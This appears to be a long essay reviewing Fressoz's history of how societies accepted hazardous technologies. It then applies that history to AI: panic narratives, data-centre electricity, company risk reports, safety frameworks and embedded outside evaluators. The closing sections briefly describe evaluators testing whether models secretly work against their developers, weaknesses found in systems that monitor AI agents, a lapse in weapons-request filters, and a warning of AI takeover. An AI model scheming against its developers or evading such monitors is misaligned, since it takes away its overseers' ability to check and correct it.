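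Britain is a rough test of the theory. It had no technical standard for ships' boilers until 1852 or for boilers on land until 1902, yet it used far more steam power than France, so British owners evidently did not need a standard to get steam accepted. Fressoz could reply that other devices made steam acceptable there, such as insurance, or inquests that returned verdicts of accidental death. That may be right, but every industrial country has some way of dealing with accidents, and if any such arrangement counts as a device, no country can be a counterexample. A fair test would require naming the device beforehand and then looking for places where opposition was strong and the device was absent. The accident figures for the two countries begin too late to help.

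The soda industry is better evidence, because one decree governed every works in France while the neighbours differed from place to place. At Septêmes, the acid ate away Rougier's condensing tunnels so fast that he had to rebuild them every two years, and he kept paying for this only while the neighbours were ready to sue. Works elsewhere held the same kind of permit, so the difference came from the neighbours' money, lawyers and persistence, and from the minister's threat of closure.

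This supports the claim that resistance could make an industry cleaner, but not that it did so "in every case". At Istres, also near Marseille, the dispute split the population into two parties. Landlords and small farmers were the *plouvino*, Provençal for white frost, and factory workers were the *fumado*, or smoke. Each had its own church, shops and festivals, and the mayor was either the factory's director or a big landowner. This conflict did not lead to a condenser. With smallpox, criticism at first made the vaccine committee more secretive, and vaccination became safer only decades later.

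Historians can also ask who wanted a rule and who wanted to be rid of it. Chaptal asked for permits in 1804 because they would protect investors, which is strong evidence of legitimation. But in Beaurain's summary of the book's last chapter, Fressoz argues that industrialists and insurers promoted the no-fault compensation of the 1898 accident law to escape an older system of safety standards, blame and damages that constrained them much more. So by Fressoz's own account, the older system had put real pressure on owners, even though many boiler owners ignored the details.

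### How the cases were chosen

Most of the technologies in *Happy Apocalypse* were adopted. A study that covers only technologies people feared and then adopted is bound to find that fear did not stop them. Beaurain notes one exception, the campaign for inoculation, which opens the book and which he calls the history of a failure. It shows that a technology can fail, but vaccination soon did the same job better, so it is not a case of a society deciding to live without something it wanted.

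Fressoz also told Cambise and colleagues that gas lighting, his first case, was a fortunate choice because it was "a good example of dubious technological progress". Choosing cases this way, though sensible for finding stories that others have missed, is a poor way to measure how often progress is dubious.

Controversies create a further bias because they leave archives. Boudia and Jas complain that social scientists study public crises and lose interest when a problem lies dormant. The most harmful activities may not have been the most controversial. In the 2026 interview, Fressoz gives an example from his recent research. European states drained peatlands to make farmland, and the peat released more carbon dioxide than steam engines did in the same period, yet historians have written at length only about the engines.

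An example with invented figures shows why this matters for prediction. Suppose that 10 of 100 new technologies turn out to be seriously harmful, and that critics gave early warning of 9 of them. A historian who looks back from the 10 disasters finds warnings in 9 cases out of 10. But suppose critics also warned about half of the 90 harmless technologies. Then 54 technologies attracted warnings, and only 9 of them, or one in six, were seriously harmful. Anyone judging a warning about a new technology needs this second proportion, but histories of ignored warnings supply only the first. No historian has counted the false alarms needed to calculate the second.

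There were plenty of false alarms in the disputes Fressoz describes, alongside warnings that were sound.

| Warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| Vaccination could transmit syphilis (Vaumes, 1800) | It did, and hundreds of children caught it in the scandals of the 1860s |
| Vaccination replaces smallpox with typhoid and tuberculosis (French doctors, 1850s) | Vaccination causes neither disease |
| Moisture from felled forests will freeze at the poles and enlarge the ice (Joseph Banks and others, early nineteenth century) | The polar ice has since shrunk |
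| Acid fumes will leave Septêmes a "desert of charred rocks" (local writers, about 1820) | Plants recovered after the manufacturers condensed the vapour |

The vaccine critics also had a political theory. Hector Carnot hinted that by keeping delicate children alive, vaccination had burdened able-bodied workers, caused mass poverty and so helped bring on the revolution of 1848. The theory about the ice comes from an interview with Fressoz that he and Nordmann published in late 2012. Fressoz rightly cites it there as proof that people of the time could think about climate on a global scale, but it is also an example of serious scientists being wrong.

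The last row shows a different kind of error. The Septêmes writers were wrong about the outcome partly because their neighbours believed them and went to court. A warning that people act on will often look exaggerated afterwards, so a tally of failed predictions would count some of the most useful warnings as mistakes. To avoid this, the tally would also have to record how people responded, which is much more work than comparing predictions with outcomes.

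### Benefits

Fressoz describes the damage soda works did to olive trees in far more detail than the benefits of soda for people who needed soap and glass. That is reasonable in a history of risk, but readers need to weigh both to judge whether going ahead was a mistake. Vaccination shows how much counting the benefits can change the answer. French life expectancy rose from about 37 years in 1810 to about 45 in 1900. Industry deserves only part of the credit, since clean water and germ theory mattered a great deal and factory towns were unhealthy. Still, a population that knowingly accepted smoke in return for wages and cheaper goods may have made a defensible choice.

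Fressoz's best answer is that the people who accepted the smoke were often not the people who breathed it. A large total benefit does not settle whether Chaptal's committee had the right to decide for a farmer downwind, much as d'Alembert had said that an average gain in years of life did not settle what one father should do. Leaving out the benefits does little to weaken this argument, which is about who decided and on what information, but it does much more to weaken the case for the word "apocalypse".

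### Two technologies that people stopped

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, fit Fressoz's scheme badly. Chemists at General Motors developed them around 1928 as a safer replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire, and for more than forty years nobody had reason to think they harmed the atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift up to the ozone layer, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. This is very nearly the awakening story that Bonneuil and Fressoz reject, in which people do damage unknowingly until scientists tell them.

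Manufacturers, with DuPont the largest, made the familiar argument that the evidence was too weak to justify a ban. But the United States prohibited the gases in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed serious damage. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve production and which they later tightened repeatedly. Rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with a fund to help the poorer countries pay for the change. Expert panels, which Fressoz lists among the means of disinhibition, advised on every step and in this case helped restrain an industry. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in the 2060s.

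CFCs were an easy case in several ways. A few companies made them, and chemists could find substitutes that let people keep their refrigerators. The first substitutes included powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to cut.

Austria rejected nuclear power even though a finished reactor, already paid for, had seemed to make it a fait accompli. In the 1970s the state's electricity companies built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and it was ready to start when the government held a referendum on 5 November 1978. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported the plant, but voters rejected it by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the plant never operated. The vote took place nearly five months before the accident at Three Mile Island, so it was not a reaction to that disaster.

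After the refusal, the electricity companies built a coal-fired station a few kilometres away, at Dürnrohr, which burned coal until 2019. Stopping a technology does not remove the need it was meant to meet, and here the replacement did more harm to the climate than the reactor would have done if it had run normally.

Opponents have also defeated smaller projects. Mabi mentions the Sivens dam in south-western France, which the authorities dropped in its original form after protesters occupied the site and a police grenade killed one of them in 2014. He concludes from Jarrige's history that no innovation is inevitable and that all of them go through conflicts with uncertain outcomes. Neither these two or three successes nor Fressoz's cases can show how often opponents win. But the successes do rule out the strong version of the thesis, that a society always finds a way to accept a danger it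 recognises.

### From old cases to a new one

Fressoz has changed his mind about what history is for. In 2007 he thought that historians could offer hindsight, a kind of "retrospective technological assessment". In 2026 he told Cambise and colleagues, "I don't believe history should be viewed as a source of lessons." He said his energy history used present difficulties to question stories about the past. He then said that historians know a great deal about the future of energy, and predicted that more efficient technology would keep failing to reduce fossil fuel use. That prediction rests on a century of measured quantities and a known mechanism, since cheaper energy encourages people to use more. The claim about disinhibition rests only on a few well-studied disputes.

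He has also changed his view of how easily societies can reshape technology. The 2007 article described innovations as malleable, developing differently under different rules. When Charlotte Nordmann asked him in 2012 whether oil could really have failed to become dominant, he answered that its triumph "was not written in advance". People had found oil in Alsace in the sixteenth century and done little with it, and in the late nineteenth century the United States had a real wind industry, which helped farmers settle the Midwest. By 2026 he was warning that the idea of society shaping technology had created "false hopes". Steelmakers have used much the same process for a century and a half, and wanting a different one does not make it available. He added that the older approach, with its focus on innovations, might suit artificial intelligence but not climate change.

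Age alone does not explain the difference, since CFCs were more than forty years old when governments got rid of them. The availability of a substitute explains more. This weakens a common inference from Fressoz's work, that a society must regulate a technology at the beginning or lose the chance. Gralla makes this inference explicitly in *Book Review*. He quotes Fressoz's statement that discussion takes place only after the first complaints or accidents, when the technology is already a fait accompli, and draws his own conclusion that unless governments regulate AI in its early days, "it will never be brought under control". France's boiler rules of 1823 do not fit the quoted statement, since Fressoz himself points out that the machines had not yet caused an accident there. Early rules may well be cheaper and easier to make, but the record does not show that late ones are impossible.

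The deeper problem with forecasting harm from this history is that the same devices accompanied both good and bad technologies. An expert committee gave false assurances about a vaccine that saved an enormous number of lives, and experts with interests in industry gave reassuring advice about factories that poisoned their surroundings. If such reassurance is about as common for beneficial technologies as for harmful ones, it is almost no help in telling them apart. Neither a captured committee nor past false alarms can prove whether a new technology is safe or dangerous.

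A narrower claim about decisions survives these objections. Public worry about a technology is weak evidence that anyone will restrain it, because the worry has to reach someone with the power to refuse. The voters at Zwentendorf had that power, and the judges at Septêmes had part of it. The parents of vaccinated children had the right to refuse but not the information. Rules that reduce a danger can also take away the power to refuse, as the 1810 decree did when it replaced the removal of a workshop with a claim for damages. While a decision is still open, people can check for this by comparing what opponents asked for with what the rule gives them. They can also check whether the body that vouches for a technology publishes the complaints it receives. The vaccine committee's habit of dropping the "observations" column was visible in its own tables decades before anyone could have measured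 the harm.

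## How past fears are used in arguments about AI

Fressoz has said very little about AI. In his April 2026 interview with Cambise and colleagues, he said in passing that a focus on innovation, which he thinks unsuited to climate change, "may be appropriate for thinking about artificial intelligence or other topics", but he did not develop the point. Bonneuil does not seem to have written about AI, so other people have drawn the comparisons between their cases and AI. Many who bring history into the debate instead use it to argue that fears of new technology are usually groundless.

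### The argument that people always panic

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* by Grady and Castro described a four-stage "Tech Panic Cycle." In the first stage, only specialists know the new tool, and critics attack imaginary harms because they have no real ones to point to. Fear then spreads as politicians repeat the critics' claims, established industries that feel threatened join in, and journalists find that alarm attracts readers. In the third stage, the public starts using the tool and the fear subsides. Finally, the critics move on to the next invention. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the period of rising panic and advised lawmakers to pause any new rules aimed at it.

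Some arguments about AI cite past fears about books, recorded sound and films. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for homicides and suicides, and one reported that an eleven-year-old had gone to an asylum for repeating lines from a dime novel. In the 1920s other papers blamed jazz for murder and delinquency, and a physician in Heidelberg said it caused tooth decay. The composer John Philip Sousa feared that records would end singing as an accomplishment. Critics of generative AI also worry about the young, the loss of skill and unemployment.

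The argument is strongest in explaining why people raise alarms. Campaigners raise money from fear, old industries want protection, and unfamiliar things are easy to misunderstand. Grady and Castro give an example from AI, in which the campaign group Access Now suggested that Microsoft had trained a voice generator by listening to Teams users, when the company had used a public collection of recordings. If alarms arise this way whether or not a technology is dangerous, a loud alarm is poor evidence of danger. Waiting also deprives people of whatever good the technology would have done them. Herz's proposal to pause vaccination for eight years or more is the best historical support for this point.

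Grady and Castro chose media whose critics now look foolish for their cycle. Like Fressoz's choice of cases, this selection does not show how often fears come true. Some of the worries were sound even in these cases. Talking pictures put thousands of American cinema musicians out of work around 1930, and the later growth of live music did not help them. In 1942 the musicians' union stopped its members from making records, a protest that Grady and Castro class as panic, and it won royalties in return for ending the ban.

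They also say that lawmakers did little to restrict the earlier technologies, but lawmakers did a good deal to restrict film. In 1897 a film projector's lamp started a fire at a charity bazaar in Paris that killed more than 120 people. A British law of 1909 required cinemas to get a licence and to put the projector in a fire-resistant enclosure, and several American states set up film censors in the following years. Cinema became an ordinary pleasure partly because fire rules made it safer.

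People do not always panic about new technology, either. The Roots of Progress, a newsletter that argues for faster technological progress, describes how hundreds of thousands of people, including President Chester Arthur, came to celebrate the opening of the Brooklyn Bridge in May 1883, filling New York's streets, rooftops and river. Six days later somebody on the packed footway took fright, and twelve people died in the crush. People had welcomed the bridge and then panicked on it within a week, which is hard to fit into a four-stage pattern.

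### The railway panic

Trains are the favourite example in popular versions of the argument. A column in The Highland County Press lists train travel first among four things people once feared. The column draws on *Fear/Less* (2024) by the Polish academic Wojciech Janicki, a book subtitled to the effect that readers' lifelong fears are probably groundless. In the usual story, doctors in the 1830s warned that the speed of trains would drive passengers mad.

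The most quoted of these warnings is probably made up. A Bavarian medical college supposedly declared in 1835 that rail travel would cause *delirium furiosum*, or raving madness. According to When the World Shook, an anonymous history website, no such college existed in Bavaria that year, and researchers who searched the state archives and the transport archive in Nuremberg found no trace of the document. The story was also implausible because people had long galloped on horseback at thirty kilometres an hour without going mad.

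Fressoz takes up the railway story in the introduction to *L'Apocalypse joyeuse*. Jarrige (2016), in *Technocritiques*, calls the supposed general opposition to railways a myth, and cites those pages, along with a 2007 book by the political scientist Daniel Boy, for their critical analysis of the myth and its uses today. The myth is useful because, if the people who objected to trains were fools, nobody needs to find out what they objected to, and anyone who objects to a later technology starts at a disadvantage.

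Some of the quotations in the French version are real but taken out of context. Speaking about a proposed line from Paris to Versailles in 1836, Arago, the astronomer who defended the forest rules, told deputies that passengers who went from summer heat into a cold tunnel might catch pleurisy. Two years later he wrote the parliamentary report recommending that private companies, not the state, build the main railways, which suggests that he did not oppose railways in general.

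In the 1820s much of the argument was about whose railway to build. Cotte (2004), in *Railways and Culture*, describes the French debate as "real and intensive" but confined to limited regional and national circles. Around Lyon, several groups wanted a line from the Loire coalfield to the Rhône valley. One proposal came from an ironmaster and another from a large horse-carriage company, the kind of business that popular history would portray as an opponent of the railway. The engineer Marc Seguin, whose project won, was at first the candidate of traders from a single town, Givors.

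Some people did fear the railways, though. Harrington, in *The Neuroses of the Railway*, writes that railways "inspired deep anxieties and provoked strong opposition" from the beginning. He finds that the medical, social and environmental objections had in common a feeling that railways were unnatural and at odds with the countryside, traditional communities, and the human mind and body. Meldolesi (2019), in *Évolution et transformation du voyage en train en France*, traces the unease of French passengers from 1840 into the early twentieth century, long after trains had become familiar and the panic cycle should have ended.

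Many of these passengers had reason to be afraid, since accidents continued after the Versailles disaster of 1842. In 1866 the London surgeon John Eric Erichsen described people who walked away from railway collisions but later developed pains, sleeplessness and memory loss. The railway companies, which had to pay damages, suspected many of them of fraud. Other doctors came to think that fright alone could cause such symptoms. American Heritage's *Railway Neurosis and the Birth of Psychotherapy* (2025) compares this fear of trains with the modern fear of flying and traces the treatment of traumatic stress partly to it. Doctors learned from these patients, but the invented madness of 1835 has become better known.

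### Warnings that failed and warnings that were false

Grady and Castro treat public acceptance as evidence that the critics were wrong, but people also accept things that harm them. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a new additive that stopped car engines from knocking. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned the next year that the exhaust would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before anyone noticed. A committee appointed by the US surgeon general found no good grounds for a ban, and motorists adopted leaded petrol. By 1935 an observer using the four stages would have placed the controversy in "Moving On". The United States began to phase out the fuel only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

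Critics also sometimes dismiss warnings before enough time has passed to test them. Grady and Castro treat *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 *Wired* article by the computer scientist Bill Joy, as discredited because the magazine ran a calmer piece eight years later. But Joy was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology over the coming decades, so eight quiet years could not refute him.

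The history of lead does not make a warning about AI any more likely to be true, however. Henderson was right because of what lead does to the body, and he could point to workers who had been poisoned. Anyone who warns that an AI system will deceive its operators, or put a profession out of work, needs evidence about that system or that profession. A list of past warnings that proved right is as easy to compile as a list of those that proved wrong, and is no better as evidence. The lead case does show that a danger can be real even when a committee has been reassuring and the public is content.

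### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use history more carefully and do not ridicule anybody's fears. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, includes electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so does not require drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

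Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about speed. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products that use them, and both from the adoption of those products by people and businesses. Each stage moves at its own pace. A hospital cannot change its procedures as fast as a laboratory can improve a model, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades. In the meantime, they think, people will do more and more of their work by supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about the technology and to build resilience, the capacity to absorb accidents and misuse. They think drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They offer all this as a worldview and as the median outcome, not as a proof.

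Fressoz's energy history supports the view that new technologies spread slowly, since steam took many decades to matter much to England's economy. But the soda works at Septêmes harmed their neighbours within a few years. People who live or work next to a new technology can suffer from it long before it shows up in national statistics, so its slow spread reassures them less.

A more serious reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits may not hold back the companies that build AI. The limits apply to hospitals, courts and factories, which have to retrain staff and satisfy regulators. An AI company can use its own models to write code and run experiments without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. If that makes invention much faster, society could face far stronger systems while it is still getting used to the present ones. AI's very rapid progress since the essay appeared in April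 2025 does not by itself refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow adoption, not slow invention. The disagreement is about whether research by AI runs into limits of its own, such as the time and computing power that experiments take. The history of steam cannot settle this, because steam engines did not design their successors.

Calling a technology "normal" also doesn't mean it is good for people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and expect AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. In Fressoz's terms, making a danger normal is the second half of disinhibition. The essay's title is easy to misread as reassurance.

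### French critics of AI

In an article in the French online review *AOC* in June 2025, the sociologist Franck Cochoy called for "anti-Luddism" and for humans to give AI a good reception. *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?* (Bonanni 2025), an open letter in reply, accuses the social sciences in its subtitle of doing AI's marketing. The word "Luddite" plays much the same role in this dispute as the frightened train passenger. The English machine-breakers of the 1810s were fighting over wages and the use of untrained labour, and they spared the machines of masters who paid the accepted rates. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of protest "collective bargaining by riot". Calling someone a Luddite for doubting that a language model thinks therefore misrepresents the Luddites, whose dispute was not about the nature of the machines.

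*À propos de l'intelligence artificielle*, an essay by the Grenoble group of technology critics Pièces et main d'œuvre, attacks the whole discussion of AI. It argues that all talk of costs and benefits, and of making AI "green", "inclusive" or "ethical", serves to impose AI on people's minds as "un fait accompli et irréversible". This argument is close to what Fressoz says about rules that adjust to a technology already in place, but it goes further than his evidence because it leaves no room for a debate that ends in refusal, as Austria's did over the Zwentendorf reactor.

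*Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), a three-way conversation published in June 2026, makes a milder criticism. It starts from the American historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is neither good nor bad, and not neutral either. The philosopher Anne Alombert, a former member of France's national digital council, studies how AI changes people psychologically and socially. These changes do not depend on accidents or misuse, since a chatbot that works as its makers intended can still alter how its users write or whom they confide in. Lists of past panics or disasters are little help here, because the question is what people do with a technology once they have stopped worrying about it.

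### Regulation against innovation

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state laws on AI. The White House listed it on its website under "eliminating state law obstruction". *Data centers* (Pramotton, 2026), a set of slides by a French engineer, quotes a summary of the order. According to the summary, the attorney general can sue states whose laws do not support American "global A.I. dominance" and can overturn those laws. Overturning them actually takes a court or an act of Congress. Dozens of laws on AI safety and consumer protection are at risk.

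The word "obstruction" implies that a country has to choose between rules and inventions. Critics often accept that choice but side with rules. In *The AI surge*, written for the British group Scientists for Global Responsibility, Inglesant (2026) warns that the rush to innovate may overtake responsible development, and lists "continued deregulation" among the causes.

The soda industry shows how a rule can cost money and still lead to an invention. Fressoz recounts in his article on Beck that well-known Paris experts, among them Clément-Désormes, tried and failed to find a way to condense the acid fumes. Rougier dug trenches at Septêmes only under pressure from lawsuits and the minister. They worked, but they cut his output. Opponents of regulation could cite only the lost output, and supporters only the invention.

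Manufacturers have sometimes wanted more regulation, as Chaptal did when he asked for national permits. Like his proposal, Trump's 2025 order would take power away from local authorities, who are closer to the people complaining. But the decree of 1810 replaced the local procedure with a national one, whereas Trump signed his order before Congress had passed any general law on AI to replace the state laws.

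Fressoz made a related point in his 2011 essay on Fukushima, writing that "our societies fetishize innovation more than ever". He argued that governments since the 1980s have rewritten economic rules to make economies more flexible and inventive, rather than simply withdrawing. On this view, the useful question about a proposed rule is which inventions it favours and who chooses them. He did not show that public control would have led to better choices, and France's nuclear programme, which he dislikes, was a state project.

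### Data centres and the promise of repair

Some defenders of AI accept that it does damage but expect it to make up for that damage. Electricity use is the best test of this because people can measure it. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most of the internet, used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. In November the agency projected 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, which roughly equals Germany's annual electricity use. Shortages of grid connections and equipment may hold the total down, since some regions have plans for far more data centres than their grids can supply.

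Ifri (2025), a French research institute for international affairs, reports that data centres used a steady 200 terawatt-hours or so a year until 2019, because efficiency gains offset a huge growth in computing. Then the gains slowed and demand grew faster. The Shift Project (2025), a French think tank that campaigns for lower energy use, reports a rise from 165 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 420 in 2024 and concludes that consumption has never levelled off. The two accounts agree more than they seem to, because most of that rise came after 2019, and comparing only 2014 with 2024 hides the years when efficiency nearly kept up.

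Greater efficiency reduces total consumption only when use grows more slowly than efficiency improves. If engineers cut the electricity needed for each calculation by three quarters by 2030, the IEA's projection would imply about eight times as many calculations as in 2025. People would want so many partly because each one would be cheaper. Fressoz described the same effect to Cambise and colleagues with the example of 1920s electric motors, which cut a factory's carbon emissions per unit of power by a factor of ten while global emissions kept rising.

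Clean electricity could break the link between computing and emissions. The Shift Project calculates that to cut the sector's emissions by 90 per cent, each kilowatt-hour could cause at most 111 grams of carbon dioxide if the sector used 200 terawatt-hours a year, and only 25 grams if it used 1,000. The electricity would emit 22 to 25 million tonnes a year in either case, but the larger sector would need power more than four times as clean. So far the United States has met much of the new demand with gas. La Tribune's *Big Tech's insatiable thirst for energy* (2026), an article by economists in Toulouse, lists the other options as connecting to the local grid, building private power plants and putting data centres into orbit, and warns that any of them could leave part of the population worse off.

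The strongest case for repair is that AI will save more emissions elsewhere than it causes. Gangloff's lecture slides, *Impacts environnementaux du numérique* (2026), quote the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, which says that wide use of existing AI applications could bring reductions "far larger than emissions from data centres". The agency put the possible saving in 2035 at about 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or some 5 per cent of the world's energy emissions, against about 300 million tonnes from all data centres in its main scenario. The savings would come, for example, from running factories, buildings and vehicles more efficiently. Even a quarter of them would exceed the data centres' emissions.

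The savings are the less certain of these two quantities. Companies are already building the data centres, while the savings depend on millions of firms and households changing what they do, and the agency itself said that nothing yet ensures they will. It also counted *existing* applications, many of which need modest computing, so its estimate is a good argument for using them but a weak one for building the much larger systems behind most of the new demand. Gangloff adds that a full account must include rebound effects and wider changes in the economy.

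Oil and gas belong on that list too. The IEA estimates that AI could increase technically recoverable oil and gas by 5 per cent and cut the cost of a deepwater project by a tenth. Fressoz gives a similar example from renewable energy, a floating wind farm that the Norwegian company Equinor uses to power oil extraction in the North Sea. Any extra fuel that people burn as a result would have to be subtracted from the savings.

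Pramotton, who works with the Shift Project, suggests asking first whether the benefits of a particular use of AI are in proportion to the need for it. To answer that, outsiders would need to know how much electricity each use takes, but technology companies have resisted pressure to publish detailed figures. Researchers can estimate how much electricity data centres consume, but without those figures they cannot compare most of it with the savings that particular applications are supposed to bring.

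## AI safety measures compared with the nineteenth-century devices

AI companies publish estimates of how dangerous their models are, write their own safety rules, let outside experts examine their work, and explain what went wrong after an incident. French officials and manufacturers did similar things with vaccines, gasholders and boilers. Neither Fressoz nor Bonneuil has compared the two sets of practices, and the similarity proves little, because some of the old measures, such as thorough boiler inspections, probably did prevent accidents. It is more useful to ask whether a measure can change what a company does. If a company would release the same models on the same day whatever its experts found, the measure mainly makes the danger acceptable.

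### Estimates of catastrophe

La Condamine quoted the odds of dying of smallpox to persuade parents to inoculate their children, whereas people who estimate the danger of AI often want to persuade companies to stop. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, said that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until people are much better at controlling and securing them.

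The companies' own estimates are more like La Condamine's, because they accompany a decision to go ahead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two long "risk reports" in 2026. In the second, it rated each of the four dangers it considered as "low" or lower. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that two of the ratings had nevertheless risen. One rose after Anthropic discovered that there had been a gap for eleven months in its automatic filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons.

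Bernoulli could compare his odds with lists of deaths, but nobody can count AI catastrophes or check whether a "low" risk means one chance in a thousand or one in twenty. The vaccine committee's reports were just as vague about complications.

Anthropic also estimates how much danger it adds, given that other companies are building similar models, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. La Condamine likewise compared inoculation with a danger people already faced. But smallpox spread whether or not anyone inoculated, whereas the danger from rival AI companies comes partly from firms that can make the same calculation. Suppose five companies together create a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, which would fall to 9 per cent if any one of them stopped and to zero if all five did. Each can truthfully report that it adds one percentage point. Anthropic's report also estimates the total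 risk from its models, which is more informative.

These ratings would reduce danger more if companies said in advance which findings would raise a rating and what they would then stop doing. The filter gap shows that Anthropic does revise its ratings in response to evidence, but also that one had been too favourable for months. The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests the most capable AI models, concluded in May that Anthropic's first report did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for the risk of AI automating AI research. By August Anthropic rated that risk "low", with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

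### Company rules and audit deadlines

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published rules for testing its most capable models and responding if they prove dangerous. METR promoted the idea in 2023 as "responsible scaling policies" and lists frameworks from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Like the French rules for gasholders and boilers, a framework sets out the precautions that make a dangerous machine acceptable.

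The French government wrote the boiler rules, and anyone who could measure a boiler wall could check whether it was thick enough. An AI company writes its own safety framework, chooses the tests and judges the results. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare this with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf.

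A dispute over one of Anthropic's thresholds illustrates the problem. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

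Anthropic's readers could not have known how close the estimate was. An AI threshold that only the company can measure has the same weakness as the boiler owner's promise of low pressure, which the Paris prefect of police rejected. A framework reduces danger if crossing a threshold makes the company take a burdensome step it had promised beforehand, but it only provides reassurance if the company can carry on as before.

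Governments have begun to add deadlines. In September 2026 the leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The French government also required fusible plates on boilers before it knew at what temperature they should melt, though it supplied the missing details within two years. The January standards will be more informative than the December appointments, particularly if they allow an auditor to fail a company.

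The government has also acted without any framework. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for about twenty days. According to the essay *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, Anthropic's safety filters had been voluntary until then, but a government agency reviewed and approved the settings of at least the cybersecurity filters before the models returned. Anthropic can no longer loosen these filters as an ordinary business decision. High-pressure boilers in France were similarly banned and then approved. Anthropic's models became more tightly regulated and more securely legal for their users.

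### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff roughly the access an employee has. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does. Six people from METR have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and may question employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove certain kinds of information agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

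A month later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed agreements with four assessors, which it describes in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models secretly work against their developers. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group stresses its right to tell the public what it was not able to assess.
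- METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own safety tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo, for example, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

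The committees that vouched for vaccination and gas lighting were not independent of what they judged. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues on similar grounds that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit, and that METR has too few people. Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

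However, friendship is a weaker conflict of interest than owning a soda works, and METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice. Its staff have also spent weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), and found new weaknesses in both. The vaccine committee never published anything comparable about its own programme.

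Money could become a larger problem. Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic admits there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see. The English boiler insurers had a stronger incentive to be right than any AI evaluator has, because they paid for explosions.

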